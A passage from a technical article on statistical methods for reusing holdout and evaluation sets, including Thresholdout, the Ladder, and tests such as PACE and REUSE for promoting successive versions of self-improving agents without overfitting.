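4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout value plus noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.

When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering. Here are two invented questions, with a threshold of four points and a budget of 20:

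| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| Holdout score | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Gap | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Noisy threshold | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Answer | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Budget left | 20 | 19 |

The builders already knew that the first system scored 86.0 percent in training, so they learn only that its holdout score is roughly the same. For the second system, they learn that the training score was far too high and get a usable estimate of the true score.

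The original experiment used data in which the attributes had no real relationship to the labels. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes per example and labels assigned by coin flip. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, by at least one standard error on each. The final classifier took a simple vote among up to 500 of the selected attributes with the strongest correlations on the training set.

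With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. Its true accuracy was 50 percent. A short calculation explains the number. About 5 percent of useless attributes pass the check by luck, or roughly 500. Their average correlation with the label on the holdout is about 0.015, so a vote among 500 of them is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{500 \times 0.015}{\sqrt{500}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.34) \approx 0.63.$$

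The analyst then repeated the procedure using Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. For a useless attribute, the training and holdout correlations typically differ by about 0.014, so Thresholdout would nearly always return the training value. The analyst therefore learned almost nothing about the holdout while choosing attributes, and the classifier's actual accuracy on the holdout stayed close to 50 percent. The reported accuracy could be off by up to four points, because Thresholdout returns the training score when the training and holdout scores differ by less than that.

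In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, enough for a perfect analyst to reach about 61 percent accuracy. Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier, so it did not protect the holdout simply by hiding everything.

Both experiments used settings too loose for the paper's proof to apply. The paper says the proof's values are not meant for direct use. For example, suppose a team wants every answer to be within five points, with 95 percent confidence, over 1,000 questions and with a budget of ten. The theorem requires about 69 million holdout items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the team could instead use a fresh set of about 2,100 items for every question, or 2.1 million in total. With these constants, Thresholdout needs less data than fresh sets only if there are more than about 3,000 questions for each unit of budget. Tighter constants are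 possible, as the paper notes, but a small team shouldn't assume the guarantee covers it.

### The Ladder

A public leaderboard usually needs to show only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt used this fact to design the Ladder, which updates only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step, and then shows the new score rounded to the nearest step. If the step is one point and the best score is 80 percent, submissions that score 60 percent and 80.6 percent both leave the leaderboard at 80, and one that scores 81.4 percent moves it to 81.

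The Ladder limits the information it reveals by limiting how often its score can change. If the step is $\eta$, there can be only about $1/\eta$ changes, because scores run from 0 to 1. To describe everything that $k$ submissions have revealed, it is enough to list which submissions caused a change and what the new scores were. This takes roughly $(1/\eta)\log(k/\eta)$ bits. The possible overfitting is then about $\sqrt{\log(k/\eta)/(\eta n)}$, while the step itself adds an error of up to $\eta$. A smaller step reduces the second error and increases the first. The best compromise gives a total error of about

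$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the worst-case error with ordinary scores grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, even if all the submissions are fixed in advance.

The guarantee is still weak at realistic sizes. For 50,000 test items, 1,000 submissions and 95 percent confidence, the best step is about three points, and the error is guaranteed only to be below about 9.5 points. If the same submissions had been fixed in advance, all 1,000 exact scores would be within about one point of their true values at the same confidence.

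Organisers would also struggle to choose a step, so Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets it automatically and announces a new best score only when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. They call this rule a heuristic, because the usual significance test isn't valid for submissions that depend on earlier scores. In the random-classifier attack with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score rose no more than luck would explain given the number of random submissions, while ordinary scores became badly inflated. Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places gave almost no protection. Rounding has to be about as coarse as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels to help, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

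Blum and Hardt also rescored Kaggle's photo-quality contest with the Ladder and got nearly the same ranking, with a few swaps in the top ten. The contest had little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable.

The Ladder does not estimate the performance of submissions that fail to set a record, so a team can't tell from the leaderboard whether such a submission was nearly as good or useless. If each account has its own Ladder, one person with many accounts can also defeat the protection by combining what the Ladders reveal. Zheng finds that the number of test items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, instead of one for each team, removes the need to assume that each team has only one account.

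A leaderboard with several criteria weakens the Ladder's protection further. Allouah and Duchi give an example with three models and two tasks. The first model has error rates of 10 and 90 percent, the second 40 and 40, and the third 90 and 10. If the two tasks count equally, the second model beats the first by ten percentage points. If only the second task counts, the third model beats the others by at least 30 points. When users weight the tasks differently, each model will therefore set a new record for some of them, and each record reveals something about the test.

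Allouah and Duchi proved that adding criteria can remove the Ladder's advantage. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed error, the test set has to grow only with $\log k$. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of $\log k$, the test set has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$, as it does for general adaptive questions, even if the leaderboard shows only which model is best and gives no scores.

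Their attacks on four language-model benchmarks suggest that the problem can arise even with only five to ten criteria. When the leaderboard showed separate scores for each task, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-back data in 95 percent of trials. The figure was 49 percent when the leaderboard showed only overall scores that set a new record.

### How many questions any method can answer

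Better-designed noise can't extend these methods indefinitely. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, in the worst case, no efficient method can use $n$ items to accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions, meaning questions chosen in response to earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about $n^2$, which matches what noise can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. If the questions are fixed in advance, the same sample can answer exponentially many.

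The result depends on three conditions. First, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, must exist. Cryptographers widely assume they do, but nobody has proved it. Second, items must have enough attributes that a sample of $n$ can't cover nearly all the possible items, since plain averages would otherwise be accurate. Third, the analyst must be an adversary who knows the true population and chooses questions to make the method fail. "Efficient" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of items and attributes.

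The proof uses a technique for catching film pirates. A studio can mark each customer's copy differently, so that if several customers combine their copies, the marks in the result still identify at least one of them. The analyst likewise writes questions whose accurate answers gradually reveal which items are in the sample. Encryption prevents the method from using the questions themselves to learn about items outside the sample. The analyst excludes each identified item from later questions. After identifying nearly the whole sample, the analyst can ask a question whose answer on the sample differs from its answer on the population.

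Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that needs no assumption about one-way functions and applies even to methods with unlimited computing power, but it requires items with about $n^2$ attributes. When items have fewer attributes, a method described by Dwork and colleagues can answer exponentially many adaptive questions if computing power is unlimited. Its running time grows with the number of possible items, which is astronomically large for images or text.

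Thresholdout and the Ladder can accept more than $n^2$ submissions because they don't give an accurate answer to every question. Thresholdout stops after a limited number of corrections, and the Ladder reports only the best score. The $n^2$ limit describes how the number of questions grows with $n$ when the allowed error is fixed. The constants can be very unfavourable, so the limit doesn't mean that a test with 1,000 items can safely answer a million questions. In the noisy-score method, halving the allowed error takes more than five times as many items, compared with four times for a single ordinary score.

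### Obstacles in practice

Thresholdout's answers are often too coarse for the decisions builders want to make. Suppose a candidate is two points better than the incumbent on the training data and no better on the holdout. With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout will probably report a two-point gain, which is entirely an artefact of the training data. A smaller threshold would catch this, but ordinary sampling differences would then use up the budget sooner. To choose between two versions, the team mainly needs a reliable yes or no, and Sun and colleagues take this yes-or-no approach for a series of versions.

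Thresholdout also works best when the training score is usually close to the true score. A large model may answer nearly all of its training questions correctly, and then almost every query will show a gap between the training and holdout scores and use up budget. But the guarantee holds for any source of initial estimates, so a team could replace the training score with the score on a separate development set. An improvement loop that edits its agent to fit the development tasks would still use up budget whenever it overfits them, but that is when the team most needs the holdout result.

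Resetting an exhausted question budget on the same holdout cancels the guarantee, because the builders keep what they learned from the earlier answers. The same problem arises if teams with separate budgets share what they learn. The owner of the holdout therefore has to count questions across everyone who might cooperate, and replace the data when the budget runs out.

The most serious limitation for language models is that these guarantees cover only what comes through the protected channel. Adding noise to the scores doesn't help if the test questions are in a model's training data, or if a developer can read transcripts of the failures. Bertran and colleagues doubt that memorised data explains their agents' results, partly because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. But they accept that this evidence isn't conclusive, and suggest using datasets collected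 after the model's training ended.

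## Accepting successive versions on one reused evaluation set

Repeatedly deciding whether a candidate should replace the incumbent is a narrower task than those Thresholdout and the Ladder handle. A yes-or-no answer reveals very little about the test items, and comparing the two versions item by item removes much of the noise. Together, these make guarantees possible with a few thousand items instead of millions.

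### Keeping whatever scores higher

Most self-improving agents keep a candidate if its score on a small fixed set rises. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that this rule is the weak point of such loops. Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent, and the two get different results on 6 of 40 items. If each of those items is equally likely to favour either version, the candidate scores higher with probability

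$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{6}{3}}{2^6}\right) = 0.34.$$

The rule therefore promotes about a third of such candidates, for as long as the loop runs.

ZayxShawn tested this on agents that used small Qwen2.5 language models to answer school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed an edit to the agent's prompt, and the agent tried the edited prompt on the same 40 development problems. A separate set of 120 audit problems measured the true effect of each promotion without influencing any decision. In one experiment, the agents' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Under the rule, 13 to 21 edits were still promoted per run, averaged over three runs for each model, and 72 to 100 percent of them brought no gain on the audit problems. The smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points from start to finish, and the largest model's score showed no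 net change.

### Betting on wins and losses

PACE, the proposed replacement, runs both versions on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The candidate wins a remaining item if it alone gets it right, and loses otherwise. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate winning each remaining item, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 25.6. With one loss the candidate needs 10 wins, and with two it needs 11.

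The threshold of 20 limits the error rate to 5 percent. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1, whatever stopping rule we use. Let $q$ be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20. If we stop when it does, we have at least 20 with probability $q$, so $20q \le 1$ and $q \le 0.05$.

Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. The team can check the wealth after every item and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without raising the error rate above 5 percent. An ordinary significance test exceeds its stated error rate if the team keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. With one of the models, early stopping let PACE use 18 percent fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

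The drawback is that the method has a low chance of accepting a real improvement (low power) when the gain is small. A loss halves the wealth, while a win raises it by half, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the disagreements. Version B from the earlier example fixed 70 of 1,000 fresh questions and broke 50, so it won 58 percent. Its wealth would end at $1.5^{70} \times 0.5^{50}$, or about 0.002, although the same counts pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Smaller bets would make small gains easier to detect but would take longer to confirm large ones.

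In the main experiment, ZayxShawn planted in the prompt a harmful instruction that the proposing model could remove. Over five runs with each of two models, PACE promoted only that repair, once per run. The simple rule made about three promotions per run, of which 42 percent were false with one model and 30 percent with the other. With the smaller model, both rules gained 57 points. With the larger one, PACE gained 74 points and the simple rule gained 54, though the simple rule's results varied widely between runs.

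Gains this large are easy to detect, and an ordinary paired test did just as well. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18, but 17 percent of the simple rule's promotions were false. Five correct promotions out of five are also weak evidence about PACE's error rate, since the true share of false promotions could still be as high as 45 percent. The experiment with no large gain available, in which PACE averaged less than one promotion per run, is better evidence.

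### One candidate or a whole run

PACE's 5 percent limit is a per-decision guarantee, which applies to each useless candidate separately. If a loop tests 100 useless candidates, the limit allows an average of five false promotions, even if every candidate is tested on fresh data. A whole-run guarantee is stricter because it limits the chance of any false promotion during the run.

Reusing the items causes a further problem that early stopping doesn't solve. The proof assumes that every bet on a useless candidate is fair at best, which can be false if someone designed the candidate using earlier results on the same items. The majority vote of 1,000 random submissions, which scores 79 percent on 1,000 coin-flip labels, is an extreme case. Against an incumbent that guesses at random, it would win about 79 percent of the disagreements. PACE would typically promote it after fewer than 20 disagreements,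 even though it does no better than chance on new items.

"Anytime-valid" therefore covers how long the team looks at one candidate, not how the team arrived at it. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem applies to one candidate at a time and treats the effect of adaptation across the loop as an empirical matter. The paper also argues that no correction across rounds is needed because reuse doesn't compound the error when each decision has its own limit. The theorem doesn't support that argument, but the practical worry behind it is reasonable because a correction across rounds that the paper tried sometimes missed the real improvement entirely.

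### REUSE counts every possible history

Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method that gives a whole-run guarantee on a reused set. The program that proposes candidates may use separate development data freely, but the only information it receives from the reused set is which candidate, if any, REUSE promoted. It receives no scores or results on individual items.

The counting argument for a holdout's answers also applies to promotion decisions. If the development data, the starting version and the proposer's random choices are fixed, the next candidate depends only on the decisions so far. With one candidate per round, the two promotion decisions before round 3 allow four possible histories, each leading to one incumbent and one candidate. An ordinary test is valid for each of these four pairs. An error budget that covers all four also covers the comparison the team actually makes.

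The number of histories doubles every round, so dividing the budget equally would soon make every test impossible to pass. REUSE gives more of the budget to histories with few promotions, which are also less numerous. Before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ histories with $p$ promotions, where $K$ is the number of candidates per round. Each comparison gets an error allowance of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}},$$

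where $\alpha$ is the budget for the whole run. The last factor has $K^{p+1}$ instead of $K^p$ because each history leads to $K$ new candidates. Adding up the allowances for all histories with the same $t$ and $p$ cancels the last two factors in the denominator and leaves $\alpha/[t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)]$. The sum of $1/[t(t+1)]$ over all rounds is 1, and the same is true for the promotion counts, so the total never exceeds $\alpha$. This covers picking the best of several candidates, repeated testing and adaptive reuse together.

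For pass-or-fail items, REUSE counts the items on which the two versions disagree and how many of those the candidate wins. It then computes the chance of getting at least as many heads as wins when tossing a fair coin once per disagreement. It promotes the candidate if this chance is at most half the allowance. It uses the other half to compute a lower bound on the size of the gain.

Take a budget of 5 percent, one candidate per round, 2,000 items, and two versions that disagree on 10 percent of items. In round 1 the allowance is $0.05/(2 \times 2) = 0.0125$. In round 10, after two promotions, it is $0.05/(110 \times 12 \times 36)$, or about one in a million. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about

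$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the versions disagree and $n$ is the number of items.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Error allowance | Smallest detectable gain | Wins needed in 200 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 2.3 points | 119 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00023 | 3.0 points | 127 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0000011 | 3.8 points | 135 |
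| 100 | 5 | about $10^{-15}$ | 5.9 points | 156 |

The allowance shrinks enormously, but the detectable gain rises slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. The formula is approximate, and a candidate with exactly the gain shown would pass about 70 percent of the time. An ordinary 5 percent test would require 113 wins in every round.

Reuse still uses the data much more efficiently than splitting it. If the team divided its 2,000 items into ten fresh sets of 200, it could reliably detect only gains of more than seven points. But teams that expect small improvements need far more data with either approach. Detecting a one-point gain with REUSE takes about 10,000 items in round 1 and 29,000 in round 10 after two promotions.

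Some increase in strictness is unavoidable, because promotion decisions alone can reveal which changes happen to help on the test set. Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing a proposer that knows the thresholds. It gives each candidate a random tweak that doesn't change true performance but may be lucky and raise the score on this test set. It also adds a real gain, just small enough that the candidate passes only if the tweak was lucky. Each promotion therefore identifies a lucky tweak. After $P$ promotions, the proposer submits a candidate that applies all $P$ lucky tweaks again, with no true gain. Their combined advantage grows in proportion to $P$ but the noise only with $\sqrt{P}$, so this candidate passes unless the threshold has risen enough. The attack resembles the majority vote but needs only yes-or-no answers. The proof covers a particular class of rules and uses scores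 that aren't simply pass or fail, so it doesn't show that REUSE's own allocation is the best possible.

### REUSE on forest data

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings. They ran the experiment 30 times with a reused set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. They measured true gains on a further 50,000 examples that no method could access. A promotion counted as false if it brought no gain on those examples.

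"Best-of-K" promotes whichever candidate improves the score most. "PACE-style" applies an ordinary paired test at the 5 percent level to every candidate, without PACE's betting or early stopping, so its results don't measure PACE's own performance. "Bonferroni-style" divides the 5 percent level by 1,600, the number of possible comparisons.

| Rule | Promotions per run, 2,000 examples | False promotions in 30 runs, 2,000 | Final true gain, 2,000 | False promotions in 30 runs, 10,000 | Final true gain, 10,000 |
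|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 examples, Best-of-K made 75 false promotions, about a fifth of its total, but still finished with the same true gain as REUSE. Its mistakes were small, with a largest loss of 0.89 points, and later improvements made up for them. A team that cared only about the final classifier would have gained nothing by using REUSE here. REUSE's advantages were fewer replacements and more trustworthy claims. Best-of-K's score on the reused set overstated its final gain by 0.43 points, while REUSE's overstated its gain by 0.05, which is within the margin of error.

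REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain from the reused set alone. Adding up its lower bounds for each promotion certified an average of only 0.9 of the 7.0 points actually gained. Comparing the final version directly with the first, under a separate 5 percent budget, certified 3.1 points.

Most of REUSE's large advantage over the Bonferroni-style rule seems to come from screening. REUSE first screened drafts on 20,000 development examples, and in ten later runs it tested only about four candidates per run on the reused set. The rival rules tested the candidates from every round on that set. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate every round. With 2,000 examples, it made 1.0 promotions per run, compared with 3.2 for the main version and 1.3 for the Bonferroni-style rule. The Bonferroni-style rule might therefore have done much better with the same screening.

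In another experiment, the test on the reused set caught candidates without a true gain that poor screening had let through. With only 500 development examples and a lenient screen, REUSE rejected all nine such candidates, and none of its 47 promotions was false. When the researchers removed the test and promoted every submission, 5 of 10 runs contained a false promotion. The final gains were again similar with and without the test.

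The evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof. Thirty runs without a false promotion are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent of runs, twice what REUSE allows. Covertype is also only one task, and it uses tabular data. The proposer could change only a few settings, and the classifiers learned from separate training data. Best-of-K could do worse with agents that rewrite their own instructions, because they have more room to store facts about particular test items.

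### New evidence for every attempt

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find in practice. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets an error budget $\delta$ for the whole run. Attempt $k$ gets an error allowance of $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, whether or not earlier attempts succeeded. If every test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most $\delta$.

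Unlike REUSE, the method doesn't limit what the proposer may learn from earlier tests. Instead it requires new observations for each candidate, drawn after the team has frozen that candidate. The team can draw these at random from the same fixed pool of items each time, but the result then applies only to average performance on that pool. The test remains valid for that purpose even if the candidate's design drew on earlier results. However, a candidate that has memorised the pool is better on the pool and will pass, so Wu and colleagues don't extend such a certificate to new examples. REUSE's guarantee does cover new examples from the same population, which is why it has to restrict feedback.

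They demonstrated the method on an image classifier, using a pool of 49,968 images and 25,000 random draws for each attempt. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat its predecessor on 3,941 draws and lost on 954, so the system adopted it. The second had been 0.4 points better on development images but won 401 draws and lost 405, so the system rejected it. On 12,804 separate images, the accepted candidate was 12 points better than its predecessor, and the rejected one was 0.04 points better than its own. Both decisions look sensible, but an ordinary 5 percent test would have led to the same ones.

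The power to detect a real improvement falls quickly as attempts accumulate. Wu and colleagues calculated it for a candidate with a true gain of 10 points, using a simple model in which every observation is a win or a loss and each test can use at most 512 observations. The test had a 28.7 percent chance of accepting the candidate with an ordinary 5 percent allowance, and a 4.6 percent chance with the allowance left for the tenth attempt. These chances are low partly because the bet was poorly chosen. The best possible test would have accepted the candidate 73.3 percent of the time in the first case and 14.6 percent in the second.

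Their simulations also compare controlling error over the whole run with a 5 percent limit on each decision. In four settings with 2,000 runs each, the per-decision rule made a false promotion in 3 to 4 percent of runs, and the whole-run rule in about 0.2 percent. But nearly all the false promotions that the whole-run rule avoided were of changes with no effect. The per-decision rule accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. The whole-run rule also rejected more useful changes and ended with a worse system in all four settings. In a separate numerical task, a rule that relied on eight trial observations made a harmful promotion in 76.5 percent of runs, while the per-decision and whole-run rules made none, so using a proper test mattered much more there than extending its guarantee to the whole run.

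### Recycling the budget and using similarity

Medical software raises the same problem, because developers want to update a model after it goes into use, but collecting a new test set for every update is expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), by a group that includes researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes letting developers reuse a test set while telling them only whether each modification is approved. As in REUSE, every sequence of answers leads to its own next candidate. With 15 modifications, there are $2^{15}-1 = 32{,}767$ possible comparisons. Dividing a 10 percent error budget equally among them would allow each comparison an error probability of about three in a million.

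Their procedures recover some of this lost power by passing an approved modification's share of the error budget to later tests. This is safe because the guarantee concerns only whether a run contains at least one mistake. A correct approval uses none of its share, and after a wrong approval the run already contains a mistake, so further mistakes don't affect the guarantee.

The procedures can also use the similarity between modifications. Chance affects the test results of similar versions in much the same way, so testing several of them adds little to the chance of a mistake. One procedure measures this similarity among the modifications submitted since the last approval. For the other, the developer writes down an automatic update plan in advance, such as retraining on all the data collected so far. The procedure runs the planned versions on the test set without ever revealing their results.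 The closer the developer's actual modifications stay to the plan, the smaller the correction. Unlike Mania and colleagues' bound for adaptive submissions, this calculation needs only the submitted models and the planned ones.

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who searches for modifications that happen to do well on a test set of 100 items. The original model was already the best possible, so every approval was a mistake. Testing each of 50 modifications at the 10 percent level, without further correction, approved at least one inferior model in 75 percent of runs. By the end, the uncorrected tests indicated that AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the share of runs with a mistake within the intended 10 percent.

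A second simulation measured power, with 800 test items and a developer who retrained an imperfect model on new data. Out of at most 15 modifications, equal division approved 2 on average, recycling alone approved 4.5, and the two procedures that use similarity approved 5 and 5.5, so recycling accounts for most of the improvement over equal division. The ranking was the same on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

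These approvals mean something slightly different from REUSE's promotions. In the simulations, each modification had to beat the original model by a margin that rose by 0.01 with every approval. A modification could pass and still be worse than the version it replaced, if that version had exceeded its own required margin by enough. The method can also compare a modification directly with the incumbent.

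### Limiting the share of bad promotions

A team may accept an occasional mistake as long as most promotions are sound. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a method for self-improving agents called TRUST, which limits the expected share of promotions that make the system worse by more than a set tolerance. Each promotion allows a larger error on later tests, because one mistake among ten promotions is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also gives more of the budget to candidates it judges promising, and its misjudgements can waste budget but do not weaken the guarantee.

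The proposer can see earlier validation results, so TRUST needs some other protection against reuse. It applies a stricter standard to items that earlier rounds have used, assuming that reuse inflates a bad candidate's measured gain by no more than a fixed amount, set at two percentage points in the experiments. The paper gives no way to estimate this amount from data, so the guarantee depends on that guess being high enough. The other settings were also loose, allowing an expected 30 percent of promotions to cause a loss of 10 points or more.

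The methods differ in what the proposer may learn from the test, what they promise and what limits their power.

| Method | Feedback to the proposer | Guarantee | Limit on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it if the score rose | Usually scores | None | Accepts most real gains, along with much noise |
| PACE | Not restricted | At most 5% error per useless candidate, if its design didn't use the items | Misses small gains |
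| REUSE | Promotion decision only | At most 5% chance of any false promotion in the run | Detectable gain rises with rounds and promotions |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Not restricted, but new draws for each candidate | At most a chosen chance of any false promotion, for the population or pool sampled | Falls with every attempt |
| Feng and colleagues' procedures | Approve or deny only | At most a chosen chance of any wrong approval in the run | Higher than equal division, through recycling and similarity |
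| TRUST | Not restricted | Limited share of promotions worse than the tolerance, if reuse bias is small | Recovers as promotions accumulate |

Gao and colleagues ran several of these rules on three benchmarks with two language models. Each run had 30 rounds and 200 validation examples, with 300 other examples for measuring true gains. Averaged over the six combinations, with five runs each, the results were:

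| Rule | Final gain | Average share of promotions with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it if the score rose | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The Hoeffding version of the Gödel machine accepted only three updates in all its runs, and a version with a different bound accepted none. Controlling error over the whole run only partly explains this, because the choice of test can matter as much as how a method divides its error allowance. With 200 examples and an error allowance of 2.5 percent, Hoeffding's bound requires a measured gain of 19 points. If two versions disagree on 20 of 200 pass-or-fail items, the exact paired test that REUSE uses would accept a new version with 15 wins and 5 losses, a gain of 5 points.

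As on Covertype, the simple rule finished close to the best, even though nearly half of its promotions brought no gain. For a prompt that the team can easily change back, testing each candidate at the 5 percent level probably prevents most such promotions with little downside. A whole-run guarantee makes more sense when one bad version could do lasting harm, as in medical software, or when the team wants to claim that every replacement was an improvement.

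## Separating development, validation and audit data over time

REUSE supports many decisions with one set of items by hiding almost everything about the results. A team can also keep several batches of items sealed and open a new one for each important decision. Its developers can then study every earlier result in full, because none of those results came from the items in the next test. The team needs a steady supply of new items, since a batch can serve as an audit set only once for any lineage.

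### The order of work

Suppose the team behind versions A and B buys 5,000 new questions, divides them at random into five batches of 1,000 and seals the last three. Version B is now in use. To build and test a version C, the team works in this order:

1. Develop candidates with batch 1, reading anything in it.
2. Compare the candidates on batch 2 and choose one.
3. Freeze the chosen candidate, the incumbent and the analysis plan.
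4. Open batch 3 and run both versions on it once.
5. Record who learned what from the results.
6. Decide whether to replace B, using the rule in the plan.
7. Reclassify batch 3 as validation or development data for every later version.

Freezing an agent means fixing everything that could change its answers. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), who also worked on REUSE, freeze the language model and its sampling settings, along with the agent's prompts, tools, workflow, code, decision thresholds and memory. If the validation runs a hosted model in full, they also require a fixed snapshot of it, because the hosting company could otherwise update the model between the test and the release.

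The analysis plan lists the metric, the margin, the number of items and the statistical test. It should also set out how to handle runs that crash. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers as failures and replaced only runs that broke for technical reasons, using criteria that didn't depend on the outcome. Without such a rule, a team could rerun the candidate's unlucky failures and leave the incumbent's alone.

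If users ask several questions in one session, the team should assign whole sessions to batches. Otherwise, the developers may read part of a conversation in batch 1 and the rest may end up in the audit.

The plan should also set the number of attempts. In an example from Lu, a bad candidate has a 25 percent chance of passing a single attempt, but a 58 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts.

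Lonkar proposes recording who learned what in an access log that lists the candidate, the items used, the grader version, the scoring rules and whether any result reached the people or program proposing changes. The last entry matters most because it determines which role the batch can play next.

The team can accept the candidate, reject it or call the result inconclusive. The incumbent stays in use unless the candidate is accepted, but Lonkar recommends recording whether the result was a rejection or inconclusive, since an inconclusive result may only mean that the audit was too small. The team may add more items only if the plan provided for it. An accepted candidate can then go to a small share of users, with conditions for stopping set beforehand. If the team edits the candidate during this trial, or the agent edits itself, the edited version is a new, unaudited candidate.

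A good result in step 2 is a poor substitute for the audit. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods by which agents improve their own prompts, memory, tools or code. The methods learned from one set of tasks. The study used 35 other tasks to track progress and choose the best version, and kept two further sets for the end.

| Method | Gain on 35 validation tasks | Gain on 55 final tasks of the same kinds | Gain on 80 tasks from other subjects |
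|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 6.3 points |
| TF-GRPO | 17.1 points | 3.6 points | −2.5 points |
| ACE | 2.9 points | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |

The two methods that tied on the validation tasks were far apart on the final ones. But the samples are small, so a gain of 17.1 points is six tasks out of 35, and a gain of 3.6 points is two out of 55. In four separate runs of AHE, the starting agent solved between 13 and 15 of the validation tasks. The table is therefore weak evidence about which method is best, but it does show that a validation gain can be a poor predictor of the gain on the final tasks.

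### What an opened audit set becomes

Each release moves the batches along by one place:

| Batch | While building C | While building D | While building E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Development | Development | Development |
| 2 | Validation | Development | Development |
| 3 | Audit | Validation | Development |
| 4 | Sealed | Audit | Validation |
| 5 | Sealed | Sealed | Audit |

Batch 3 remains good evidence about C because the team froze C before opening the batch. For D, the batch becomes validation data, or development data straight away if the builders read C's failures on it. A batch can skip a role in this sequence but can't return to an earlier one.

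Rejecting a candidate uses up a batch just as accepting one does, because the rejection influences what the builders try next. The team in this example can therefore run only three audits, whatever their results. It can save them for releases and use validation data for everyday choices. When the sealed batches run out, it has to buy more questions or switch to a method such as REUSE that restricts feedback.

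When D is ready, the team should run both C and D on batch 4. Comparing D's score on batch 4 with C's score on batch 3 would mix the change in the system with any difference in difficulty between the batches. Random splitting keeps that difference small here, but batches collected in different years may differ enough in difficulty to distort the comparison, as the old and new ImageNet photographs did.

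Cai and colleagues give another reason to collect new data after each replacement. Their tests treat tasks that the current agent fails differently from tasks it solves. Once a new agent takes over, those pass/fail labels still describe the old agent.

Reclassifying data that has already been used can leave much less for testing. Cai and colleagues used DS-1000, a public set of 1,000 data science programming problems. Because 516 of the problems had already been used in pilot studies, the researchers excluded them, more than half of the benchmark, before the main experiment began.

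### A further sample for the published gain

Because of the winner's curse, the gain measured in a successful audit is probably a little too high. This matters if the team publishes it as an estimate of how much better the new version is.

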